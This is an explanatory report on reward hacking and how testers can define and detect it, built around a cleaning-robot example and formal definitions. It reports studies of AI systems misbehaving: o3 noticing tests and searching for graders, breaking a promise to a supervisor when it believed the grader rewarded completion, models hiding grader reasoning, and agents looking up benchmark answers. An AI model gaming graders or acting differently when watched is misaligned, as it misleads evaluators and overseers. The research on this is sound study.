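A language model's written reasoning is one kind of evidence about what it is seeking. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) studies "metagaming", which is reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. Over a stretch of o3's capability training, before any safety training, the share of samples from alignment tests in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming in general also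 rose on capability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where reasoning length stayed roughly constant. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often as training went on.

Later training reduced metagaming unevenly. Between the end of this stretch and the released o3, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples in a test about falsifying logs, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in a test with an impossible coding task. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the larger drop means that the model stopped reasoning this way or stopped writing it down. The behaviour is rare in real use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

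A model's written reasoning doesn't always show what drives it. The model may use "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or it may track reward without mentioning it. In 2026, Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model reasoned about being graded at significant rates and did not always say so. Højmark and colleagues studied an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, and report that a monitor reading its internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

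Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research therefore tested behaviour directly. If a model is seeking reward, changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards should change what it does. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

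The design requires a conflict between the grader and another authority. If the documents had only described a grader that favors a certain style of code, a model trying to please its users might have inferred that users like that style too. Models made this kind of inference in early trials.

Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only with a restricted tool. To get access to the tool, they had to promise a supervisor never to use it. The researchers ran this experiment on an early and a late version of o3 from the same stretch of training.

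| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. This might only mean that later versions absorb invented documents better, so Højmark and colleagues ran similar tests on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and on conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against company leaders. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their choices in conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little. A general improvement in absorbing documents should have affected both.

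The versions of o3 tested had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the released model. When the researchers checked the method on models they had trained to favour a known authority, it usually identified the right one, but a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. Højmark and colleagues put this down to weak training of that model.

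Their definition of reward-seeking is also broader than the behaviour Turner doubted. It includes any model that seeks the grader's approval, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The o3 results are strong evidence that training can make behaviour depend on beliefs about the grader, but they don't show that the model values reward above everything else, so Turner's prediction could still be correct.

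Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately, which matters for clause 3.1.65. OpenAI observed very little successful reward hacking during the part of training when metagaming rose. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had already learned to hack in training. One, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was far more responsive to the grader's supposed taste in code, with a difference of 86 percentage points compared with 33 for the original model. The other, based on Kimi K2.5, reached only 15 points, up from 2. In the settings tested, a model can evidently hack its reward while paying fairly little attention to what it believes about graders. A tester who required proof of reward-seeking would therefore miss some reward hacking.

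### The evaluator's intent

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), holds that the validity of a measurement depends on whether the model's solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's motive. In its position, which NIST published in November 2025, CAISI does not limit cheating to breaking an explicit rule, and it doesn't try to work out whether the model understood, or should have understood, that a solution was unwelcome.

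According to CAISI, an unintended solution may mean that the result won't hold outside the test, and it makes comparisons unfair to models that follow the intent of the instructions more closely. In one of its examples, the company Scale AI caught models searching the internet for the answers to benchmark questions. When the company blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. The original scores overstated what the models could do unaided, whether or not the models knew that searching was wrong.

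This position concerns evaluations, and CAISI mostly reserves the term "reward hacking" for training. But the position fits the weaker reading of "to maximise", because both depend on what the agent did and how the score changed. It also means testers don't have to establish whether the agent was seeking the reward, which they often can't do, since few of them can retrain a model on invented documents or read its internal activity.

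CAISI treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate and important issue for real-world use. METR's finding that o3 could often recognise that its cheating went against the user's wishes relates to this issue. Motive also affects what happens after the grader is fixed. Rejecting skipped tests removes the benefit for a model that has learned only to mark difficult tests as "skip", but a model that is working out what the grader checks may look for another way to pass.

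## What the original objective is and who decides it

Clause 3.1.65 defines reward hacking relative to "the original objective", but the guide's list of terms does not specify whose objective that is. It could be any of several people's, and they may want different things. The same behaviour can then be a reward hack under one person's objective and a success under another's. CAISI instead compares a model's solution with the evaluator's intent.

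### Four candidates

The original objective could be what the designer had in mind, what the written requirements specify, what the user asked for, or what the user would accept on seeing the result. These often match, but not always.

Suppose a company sells the cleaning robot. Its designers wanted it to remove dirt from rooms, but their written requirements call only for a floor on which the camera detects no dirt. An owner expecting guests tells the robot to make the living room look tidy by six. The robot pushes all ten units of dirt under the rug, and the owner is annoyed to find them the next morning.

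| Candidate | Objective | Met? | Reward hack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' intention | dirt out of the room | no | yes |
| Written requirements | no dirt visible to the camera | yes | no |
| Owner's request | room looks tidy by six | yes | no |
| What the owner would accept | tidy room, with no dirt under the rug | no | yes |

The robot did the same thing and earned the same 10 points in every row, so only the choice of objective changes the verdict.

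The last two rows differ in a way that is common with deployed agents. According to Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, an agent often receives a task description that leaves part of the user's intention open, and the cheapest plan that fits the words is one the user would not have accepted. They see this as the same defect as a faulty reward in training, because in both cases what someone specified differs from what they meant. (Formal work represents what they meant by a "true reward", a function assumed to measure the objective perfectly.)

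### Choosing between them

The most natural reading of the clause is that the original objective is what the designer intended. ISO/IEC's notes on reinforcement learning allow the system designer to define the objective, and the 2021 testing syllabus refers to the designer's intent. But designers often have no intention for the situation that causes trouble. *Spec bugs* (Hollander, 2025) describes a delivery robot that stood still and kept a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the sidewalk. Hollander, whose company Foretellix helps others test autonomous vehicles, suspects that nobody had thought a robot doing nothing could be unsafe.

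Designers can also have more than one purpose, and so can judge the same behaviour in different ways. *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over. This is a failure if the purpose is to stack blocks, but Krakovna and colleagues call such behaviour "a good sign" when the purpose is to compare learning algorithms, because the algorithm found a new way to achieve the objective it was given.

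A tester can read written requirements before the test, but they often lack detail. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues note in the 2026 syllabus that the requirements for many AI systems begin as vague goals and that the training data implicitly supplies the rest. In Hollander's example, engineers train a single model to do all the driving in a self-driving car, and the initial specification amounts to imitating good human drivers but driving more safely than they do. The engineers then add scenarios and checks, which in a sense become the specification.

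What the user would accept is probably closest to what people care about, but it depends on how much the user sees. The owner, seeing only a flat rug at six o'clock, would have been delighted. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which an agent being judged on grasping an object learned to fool the judge by hovering its hand between the camera and the object. The judge approved because the hand seemed to be holding the object.

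The word "original" narrows the meaning a little. A reward function is an attempt to capture an objective, so the objective has to come first. The original objective therefore can't be the reward function itself or a wish someone forms after seeing the result. If the owner decides the next morning that the robot should also have dusted the shelves, that is a new objective, and the robot did nothing to the detriment of that objective the night before.

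The most workable reading is that the original objective belongs to whoever set the task. During training that is the developer, in an evaluation it is the evaluator, and in everyday use it is mostly the user, within limits the developer has set. The requirements written beforehand and the user's reaction afterward are both evidence of what that person wanted, but neither is conclusive.

On this reading, the answer in the rug case depends on who set the task. The designers set it when the company trained the robot, so a policy of hiding dirt was a reward hack then. The owner set it on the evening of the party. The robot failed again if the owner assumed the dirt would leave the room, but if the owner cared only about how the room looked to the guests, it did not fail that evening, even though the same policy had been a reward hack in training.

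### When the reward is the only oracle

Even when everyone agrees on the objective, a tester needs a way to tell whether the system met it, called a test oracle. The ISO/IEC guide's entry for "test oracle" (3.1.76) gives specifications, comparison with a similar program, and asking a human expert as examples. The next entry defines the test oracle problem as the challenge of determining whether a test has passed or failed for given inputs and a given state.

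A tester can check a payroll program by working out the right tax by hand and comparing it with the program's output. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues list several reasons why AI systems are harder to check. Specifications may be incomplete or missing, and some tasks are too complex for a person to check. Correctness can also be a matter of opinion, as with virtual assistants, because different users expect different things from them.

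The reward function is a tempting oracle, since it is often the most precise statement anyone has made of what the system should do. But it can't serve as the only oracle for reward hacking. Suppose a tester passes any version of the cleaning robot that scores at least 8, and a colleague passes any version that removes at least 8 units of dirt:

| Policy | Reward | Dirt removed | Verdict from the reward | Verdict from the dirt removed |
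|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | 0 | 0 | fail | fail |
| clean | 8 | 8 | pass | pass |
| cover | 10 | 0 | pass | fail |
| careless | 9 | 9 | pass | pass |

Comparing the last two columns reveals the hack. A tester who has only the reward can't make that comparison and would rank "cover" as the best of the four policies. More testing wouldn't help, since "cover" would keep getting perfect scores. Raising the pass mark would make matters worse, because at 10 points only "cover" would pass.

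A second oracle has to use information that is independent of whatever the agent exploited. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues warn that a reference system used for comparison should ideally share no software components with the system under test, since a shared defect can make both produce the same wrong result. Similarly, a second program that read the same camera would also pass "cover".

### Passing verification and failing validation

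Software testers' distinction between verification and validation applies here. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* syllabus (2024) defines verification as checking whether a system meets its specified requirements, and validation as checking whether it meets the needs of users and other stakeholders in the environment where it will operate. The syllabus warns against the "absence-of-defects fallacy", the belief that verification is enough to make a system successful. A team can test every requirement and fix every defect it finds, and still deliver a system that doesn't meet its users' needs.

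Reward hacking typically passes verification but fails validation. "Cover" meets the company's requirement that the camera detect no dirt on the floor, but it leaves all the dirt in the room, and the owner needs it gone.

This holds only when the requirements have the same gap as the reward function. If the company had required the robot to remove 80% of the dirt by weight, "cover" would fail verification too, and nobody would need to ask what the owner wanted. Better requirements can therefore turn some reward hacks into ordinary, checkable defects, even if the reward function is unchanged.

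A system can also pass verification without meeting its requirements. The word-guessing system in ASTQB's exam question would do so if it actually made more than five guesses and the tester checked only the record. Its requirement is fine, but the tester would need different evidence. The robot does meet its requirement, but the requirement is badly written and the company should rewrite it.

The ISTQB glossary blurs this distinction by defining a reward function as one that "defines the success of reinforcement learning". Taken literally, that definition conflicts with the glossary's definition of reward hacking, because no activity that raises the reward could then count as a failure.

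Reading "success of reinforcement learning" as the success of the training process reconciles them. Training succeeded with the cleaning robot because it found the policy with the most reward, even though the robot is still bad at cleaning. Krakovna and colleagues similarly separate the design of learning algorithms, which should produce agents that get high reward, from the design of rewards, which should capture the intended outcome. The ISO/IEC guide avoids the difficulty by using "definition of success" for the objective and treating the reward as a possible measure of how close the system came to it. A tester who has both documents should prefer the guide's wording.

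### The bad-specification argument

Some people object to the whole idea that a system which hacks its reward has done anything wrong. Their argument has three premises:

1. The reward function is what tells the system what to do.
2. The system did what the reward function rewards.
3. A system that does what people tell it to do has not failed.

The conclusion is that the only fault lies in the specification. "Reward hacking" would then be a misleading name for a designer's mistake.

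The first two premises have good support. Krakovna and colleagues attribute these behaviours to misspecification of the intended task rather than to any flaw in the learning algorithm, though they still regard the behaviours as a problem. *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar point with the example of a captive dolphin in Mississippi that learned it would be rewarded for bringing trash to its handler. The dolphin began storing trash in a corner of its habitat and tearing off small pieces to earn more fish. The paper concludes that machines, like people and animals, respond to the incentives they face.

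Clause 3.1.65 describes an outcome without assigning blame. An agent acts, its reward goes up, and the original objective suffers. This description can apply even when the designer is entirely at fault.

The third premise is the weak one, at least for testers. In ISTQB's terms, a person makes an error, the error produces a defect, and the defect may cause a failure, in which the system doesn't do what it should or does what it shouldn't. ISTQB states that a defect can be in a requirements specification, so a failure caused by the specification is still a failure. For the cleaning robot, the designer's oversight is the error, the points rule is the defect, and the dirt under the rug is the failure.

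A bad specification can also exist for years without any reward hacking, so the argument is wrong to equate the two. ISTQB notes that some defects never cause a failure, and the robot's points rule is equally flawed whether the robot cleans or covers. Krakovna and colleagues add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight misspecification, while a poorer one would miss it and end up closer to the intended outcome. Two agents trained on the same faulty reward can therefore behave quite differently, and the bad specification alone doesn't explain the difference.

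The argument is right that fixing a reward hack may mean changing the specification. Hollander defines a "spec bug" as a failure of the stated requirements to capture what people actually want, and complains that the usual account of testing leaves such bugs out. In that account, testers find faults in the machine and developers change the machine until it obeys the specification. Changes to the specification can be difficult to get right. For the Lego task, Krakovna and colleagues would add that the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. A designer could easily forget one of these requirements.

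### Surprises that the designers welcomed

Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake, and it is a useful test of both the definition and the argument against it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who was with the DeepMind team in Seoul, on the move. It was a shoulder hit, which Go players learn to play only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth.

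The first two premises of the bad-specification argument hold for both move 37 and the flipped block. Each system did what its reward function rewarded, and the result surprised people, so these premises can't distinguish the two cases. The difference is that DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win and the move helped it win, while the people who built the Lego task wanted a stack and didn't get one.

Move 37 also shows that "the designer's intention" has to mean the result the designers wanted, together with any limits on how to get there. If it meant the method they expected, every original solution found by reinforcement learning would be a reward hack. The same move would have been a poor result if DeepMind had built AlphaGo to teach beginners the conventional style but still rewarded it only for winning.

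First reactions are also unreliable here. A panel of experts might well have rejected AlphaGo's move when it was played. According to Silver, players now consider it reasonable, and it has become part of what people know about the game. The robot's owner made the opposite mistake, approving of the room at six but regretting it in the morning.

Krakovna and colleagues place move 37 and the flipped block at opposite ends of a spectrum, and write that there is no objective way to distinguish between such solutions. That seems right if one looks only at the behaviour. Once somebody has decided what the objective is, many cases are easy to judge, since the rules of Go determine who won and anyone can see whether one block is on top of another.

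The original objective is still hard to identify when the designers welcome a result they hadn't asked for. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a bug in the simulator. The slide is useless if the team wanted a gait for a real robot, because real floors don't have the bug, but they might be happy with it if they only wanted a figure to cross the screen. Asking how they planned to use the result would usually settle the question. But if the team says afterwards that sliding was fine all along, it may be describing its original objective or adopting a new one, and a tester can't easily tell which without a statement written before the test.

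### When the instructions forbid the shortcut

The argument that reward hacking reflects a bad specification looks strongest when nobody thought to rule the shortcut out. Developers can rule it out explicitly for language models, which can receive instructions in words as well as a reward. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes several alternative prompt additions that set quite different objectives for the same kind of work. Under each of them, a model could get the grading script to pass without solving the problem.

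| Addition to the prompt | Stated objective | Reward hack under clause 3.1.65? |
|---|---|---|
| asks the model to hack whenever it can, to help the developers understand their training environments | expose weaknesses in the environments | no |
| makes passing the grading script the only goal, with the task description as a guide | make the script pass | no |
| passes no judgement on hacks | none added, so presumably to solve the problem | yes |
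| calls hacks undesirable and tells the model to solve problems normally | solve the problem without hacks | yes |

In the first row, the activity falls outside the clause because it serves the stated objective, even though it is called a "reward hack" in the prompt. This assumes the developers meant what they wrote. If they invited the hack only to see how the model would react, and still wanted working code, then working code would be the original objective and the hack would fall within the clause.

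In the last row, the first premise of the bad-specification argument no longer holds, because the model had an instruction besides the reward function and violated that instruction. A defender of the argument could still fault the specification because the grading script did not enforce the ban, and Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly enough to include the reward and the training environment. But this specification also stated the ban in plain words, and what the developers wrote and asked for matched what they wanted. It is therefore hard to argue that the specification alone was at fault.

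An explicit ban doesn't by itself change the behavior of an agent that can't read. If the cleaning robot's designers wrote "do not hide dirt" in its manual, a tester would know for certain what they wanted, and "cover" would plainly count as a reward hack. The robot would still hide dirt, because the points rule would still award 10 points for it.

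## When the objective counts as harmed

Clause 3.1.65 covers a gain in reward only if it comes "to the detriment of meeting the original objective". A detriment is a loss, and a loss needs something to compare with. The cleaning robot's "cover" policy earns 10 points and removes no dirt. How much the owner loses by it depends on what the robot would have done instead:

| Alternative to "cover" | Dirt the alternative removes | Loss from "cover" |
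|---|---|---|
| careless | 9 | 9 |
| clean | 8 | 8 |
| idle | 0 | 0 |

The clause doesn't name the alternative. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of reward hacking that deal with this omission in different ways. These definitions assume a true reward (here, the dirt removed) and call the reward used in training a proxy.

### Pairs of policies that the rewards rank differently

Skalse and colleagues do without a fixed baseline. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that:

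J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy is hackable if there is at least one pair of policies, π and π′, for which switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return J₁ and lowers the true return J₂. For the robot, switching from "clean" to "cover" raises the points from 8 to 10 and lowers the dirt removed from 8 to 0, so the points rule is hackable. Switching from "idle" to "cover" wouldn't be enough, because the dirt removed stays at 0 and the definition requires a fall.

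Without "cover", the other three policies get the same return from both rewards, and the same points rule is unhackable. So hackability depends on what the robot can do as well as on the rule.

Skalse and colleagues use another cleaning robot to show how hard it is to predict whether a simplified reward is safe. The owner values three rooms equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. In a second example, the proxy gives one point for each room. It is unhackable if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if the third is worth 3, because it ranks cleaning the first two rooms (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning the third alone.

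### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues concerns the set of all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may involve chance. On that set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

The reason is that mixing policies fills in the gaps between them. Suppose the rug is small and hides only 5 units of dirt, and that the robot has three policies:

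| Policy | Reward | Dirt removed |
|---|---|---|
| idle | 0 | 0 |
| cover | 5 | 0 |
| clean | 8 | 8 |

No switch here raises either the reward or the dirt removed while lowering the other, so the rule is unhackable. Suppose the robot can also toss a coin before each run, cleaning on heads and idling on tails. On average, it then earns 4 points and removes 4 units of dirt. Switching from the coin toss to "cover" raises the reward from 4 to 5 and lowers the dirt removed from 4 to 0, so the rule is now hackable.

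The same argument works in general. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. A mixture can play the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise steadily from their lowest value to their highest, so any other policy π matches one mixture on the first reward, at λ = α, and one on the second, at λ = β. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between them would score higher than π on one reward and lower on the other, which would make the rewards hackable. So α and β must be equal for every policy, and both rewards rank all policies the same way.

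That argument requires policies that toss a coin once and remember the result. For policies that look only at the current state, Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the fact that a return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. The conclusion still holds if policies with a low proxy return are excluded, or if only nearly deterministic policies are allowed.

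If a finite set, however, contains at least two policies that visit states and actions differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. To find one, Skalse and colleagues gradually change the true reward until it reverses the order of two policies. Just before the reversal the two policies tie, and a reward with that tie loses a distinction without reversing anything. The theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, and a designer's own proxy may well not be one.

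Neither theorem measures how likely or how large a loss is. A proxy that misranks two policies by a hundredth of a unit of dirt is as hackable as one that leads to "cover". Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about which policies training will reach, and they call their definition "arguably too strict". It even counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training is unlikely to find. Their example is that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. A tester can therefore assume that nearly any reward function is hackable, but would still need evidence that a particular agent had hacked it.

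### Losses against a baseline policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) compare results against a policy chosen in advance, which they call the base policy. This lets their definition exclude absurd proxies, since training an agent on the exact opposite of the true reward gives bad results but isn't a hack. The base policy also provides a threshold, which they want because a mediocre result isn't necessarily a hack either.

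Their definition has two parts. First, the proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the baseline policy visits. The correlation, r, must be above 0, and it is 1 when the two rewards rise and fall exactly in step. Second, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the baseline:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

In one traffic simulation, the true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate under ordinary human driving, but a trained agent learns to block the highway's on-ramps with the cars it controls. Traffic on the highway speeds up, while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

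For the cleaning robot, whether "cover" counts as harming the objective depends on the baseline. The second row below uses the untrained robot as the baseline. It picks each of its four policies a quarter of the time, and the row treats that pick as a single action.

| Baseline policy | Correlation under it | Dirt the baseline removes | Is "cover" a reward hack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 1 | 8 | yes |
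| untrained robot | 0.45 | 4.25 | yes |
| idle | undefined, since nothing varies | 0 | no |

Skalse and colleagues' definition gives one answer for all three rows, that the points rule is hackable.

The definitions can also disagree about a robot partway through training. After one round of the toy training loop, the robot averages 9.07 points and removes 5.37 units of dirt. After three rounds, it averages 9.22 points but removes only 4.76 units. Reward has risen while dirt removed has fallen, which is the reversal that Skalse and colleagues look for. But the untrained robot removes only 4.25 units, so by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition no hacking has happened yet. By round 5, the robot removes 4.14 units, less than the untrained robot, and meets their definition too.

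### A penalty for straying from the baseline

Laidlaw and colleagues use their definition to derive a way of preventing hacks. A proxy is reliable for the states and actions the baseline policy visits, so they penalise the agent for departing from them. They measure the departure by the chi-squared divergence, χ², between the two policies' occupancy measures, which are how often each policy takes each action in each state. To calculate χ², they divide each action's frequency in each state under the trained policy by its frequency under the baseline, subtract 1, and average the results over what the trained policy does. A robot that always covers does so four times as often as the untrained robot, so χ² = 4 − 1 = 3.

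Training then maximises:

J(π, proxy) − λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²)

σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the baseline, a measure of how much it varies. The weaker the correlation, the heavier the penalty. For the cleaning robot, with the untrained robot as baseline, λ comes to about 3.5:

| Rounds of training | Average reward | Reward minus penalty | Average dirt removed |
|---|---|---|---|
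| 0 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 9.07 | 7.00 | 5.37 |
| 5 | 9.35 | 6.65 | 4.14 |
| 10 | 9.61 | 5.84 | 2.75 |
| 30 | 9.96 | 4.16 | 0.38 |

The penalised score and the amount of dirt removed both peak after round 1, although the score's formula uses the true reward only through r. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that whenever a policy's penalised score beats the baseline's, its true reward does too. After round 1, their theorem guarantees that the robot removes at least 0.59 more units of dirt than the untrained robot, and it actually removes 1.12 more.

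The guarantee applies only if the trained policy does nothing that the baseline never does. With "clean" as the baseline, the correlation is 1, but "clean" never pushes dirt under the rug, so the guarantee doesn't apply to "cover".

They tested the method in five environments. The table shows the median true reward across five runs in each environment, with traffic and insulin in thousands. Higher numbers are better.

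| Environment | Baseline policy | Trained on proxy alone | Trained on proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not attempted |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Agents trained only on the proxy ended below the baseline every time, and adding the penalty brought every result above it. In the traffic and insulin tasks, agents trained with the penalty got more than 80% of the improvement achieved by training on the true reward, but in the pandemic task they got only about 16%.

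Developers of language models commonly use another penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' choices of action. KL divergence is zero when two policies give every action the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. Penalising differences in choices of action worked poorly for insulin, because repeating slightly smaller doses took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. For the language model, where choices and occupancy are equivalent, chi-squared did slightly better than KL (16.94 against 16.81).

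Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the true reward, which a real developer normally wouldn't know. Nobody has a principled way to find r in practice either. Liu and colleagues instead train the agent against the worst reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy. Their agents did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' in those worst cases. However, the method still requires a value for r, and the worst case can be arbitrarily bad in states the baseline never visits.

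### Choosing the baseline

The stronger the baseline, the more often a policy will count as a hack, so a developer or critic who can choose any baseline can easily manipulate the verdict. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) raise this objection to Laidlaw and colleagues' definition in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, because a policy that does worse than a very good one may do no harm. They consider several alternatives.

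Reinforcement learning theory often uses the best achievable result as a baseline, but this makes every imperfection count as a loss. "Clean" removes one unit less than "careless", and nobody would call that a detriment in the sense of the clause. The worst achievable result is too lenient a baseline, because almost any result looks good in comparison. A third option is the result of an agent that acts at random, but random actions are nearly harmless in some settings and disastrous in others.

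Marklund and colleagues prefer to ask what would have happened with no agent at all. This can differ from "idle", because people go on acting. If the owner would have swept up 6 units of dirt but leaves the room alone because the floor looks clean, "cover" has left the room with 6 more units of dirt than it would have had without the agent. If the owner would have left the dirt anyway, "cover" has done no harm.

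They also argue that one baseline can't measure how bad a loss is, since a robot that knocks over a vase and one that wrecks the house both fall below it. So they add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. In their grid-world example, the no-agent value is about 7.8 and the unrelated value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has lost about half of the difference.

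The no-agent baseline suits the study of catastrophe better than it suits clause 3.1.65. The clause's test is whether the activity hurt "meeting the original objective", and whoever set the objective expected the agent to work towards it. A cleaning robot's behaviour shouldn't fall outside the definition just because its owner is untidy. The fairest baseline is a policy that pursues the objective without the exploit and that the developer could have had, such as an earlier version of the agent or one trained with the loophole closed. For the cleaning robot, that policy is "clean", and the loss is 8 units.

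### Goodhart's law and the turning point

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart for his 1975 work on monetary policy, is the idea that targeting a measure makes it less reliable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's list of four variants of the law, only some of which involve a detriment to the original objective.

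In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the true reward plus random noise, so choosing the highest score partly favors answers with high noise. If the true reward and the noise vary equally, and both follow a bell curve, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy has a true reward that is, on average, only 1 point above average. The true reward still rises with the proxy, so the objective is not harmed.

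In the extremal variant, a proxy that works for ordinary behaviour stops working for extreme behaviour, and the true reward can fall. For example, longer answers may be better up to a point, but a reward model keeps favouring length beyond it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) expresses such a reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is real quality, s is a rewarded feature that is not part of real quality, and α is the weight given to real quality. The robot's points rule fits this form because it gives the same points for hiding dirt as for binning it.

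In the causal variant, the proxy and the objective are correlated only because something else causes both. Informative answers may tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer won't make it informative. In the adversarial variant, the agent deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their findings might not hold for models that could.

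Those findings were the first careful measurements of how the loss grows. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people. They used its judgements to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked how the gold score changed. For the optimisation, they used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest.

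With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy scores 0. The parameter α describes the early gain and β the later decline, and both come from fitting the data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000 before running that experiment.

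On these curves, the gold score can fall from its peak and still be above its starting value of 0. In best-of-n sampling, it peaks at d = α/2β and returns to 0 at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, it returns to 0 at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Past the peak, further optimisation lowers the true reward, so Skalse and colleagues' condition holds. If the starting policy is the baseline, Laidlaw and colleagues' condition holds only once the score drops below 0. A developer who compares the final model only with the starting one could miss a decline that leaves the score above 0.

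Bigger proxy models and more training data both reduced the decline. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at nearly the same distance, although Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. A KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping early, though they thought this might depend on their settings.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty proxies for four environments and trained agents of different abilities on them. For five proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those cases it dropped suddenly at some level of ability. In the traffic simulation, agents with small neural networks merged their car onto the highway, slowing the other cars slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped it on the ramp. Training for longer or giving the agent finer control could also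 lower the true reward.

A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. Pan and colleagues also found that most of their proxies correlated positively with the true reward, including some that agents hacked. But four of the nine proxies did no such damage. In the arcade game Riverraid, where agents were rewarded for surviving without shooting, larger agents flew better and so scored more points.

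### What later work found

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as:

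√min(log M, K)

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. Letting K grow faster than log M risks over-optimising, and keeping it below log M wastes data. Because of the logarithm, 500 times as many comparisons raise the limit by only about 40%.

The experiment testing this used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, and a curve in log M explained 99.0%. The experiment therefore barely distinguishes the two, but it rules out growth in proportion to M (57.1%) or √M (80.3%). The formula limits the gain at the best stopping point but doesn't predict how far the true reward falls after that.

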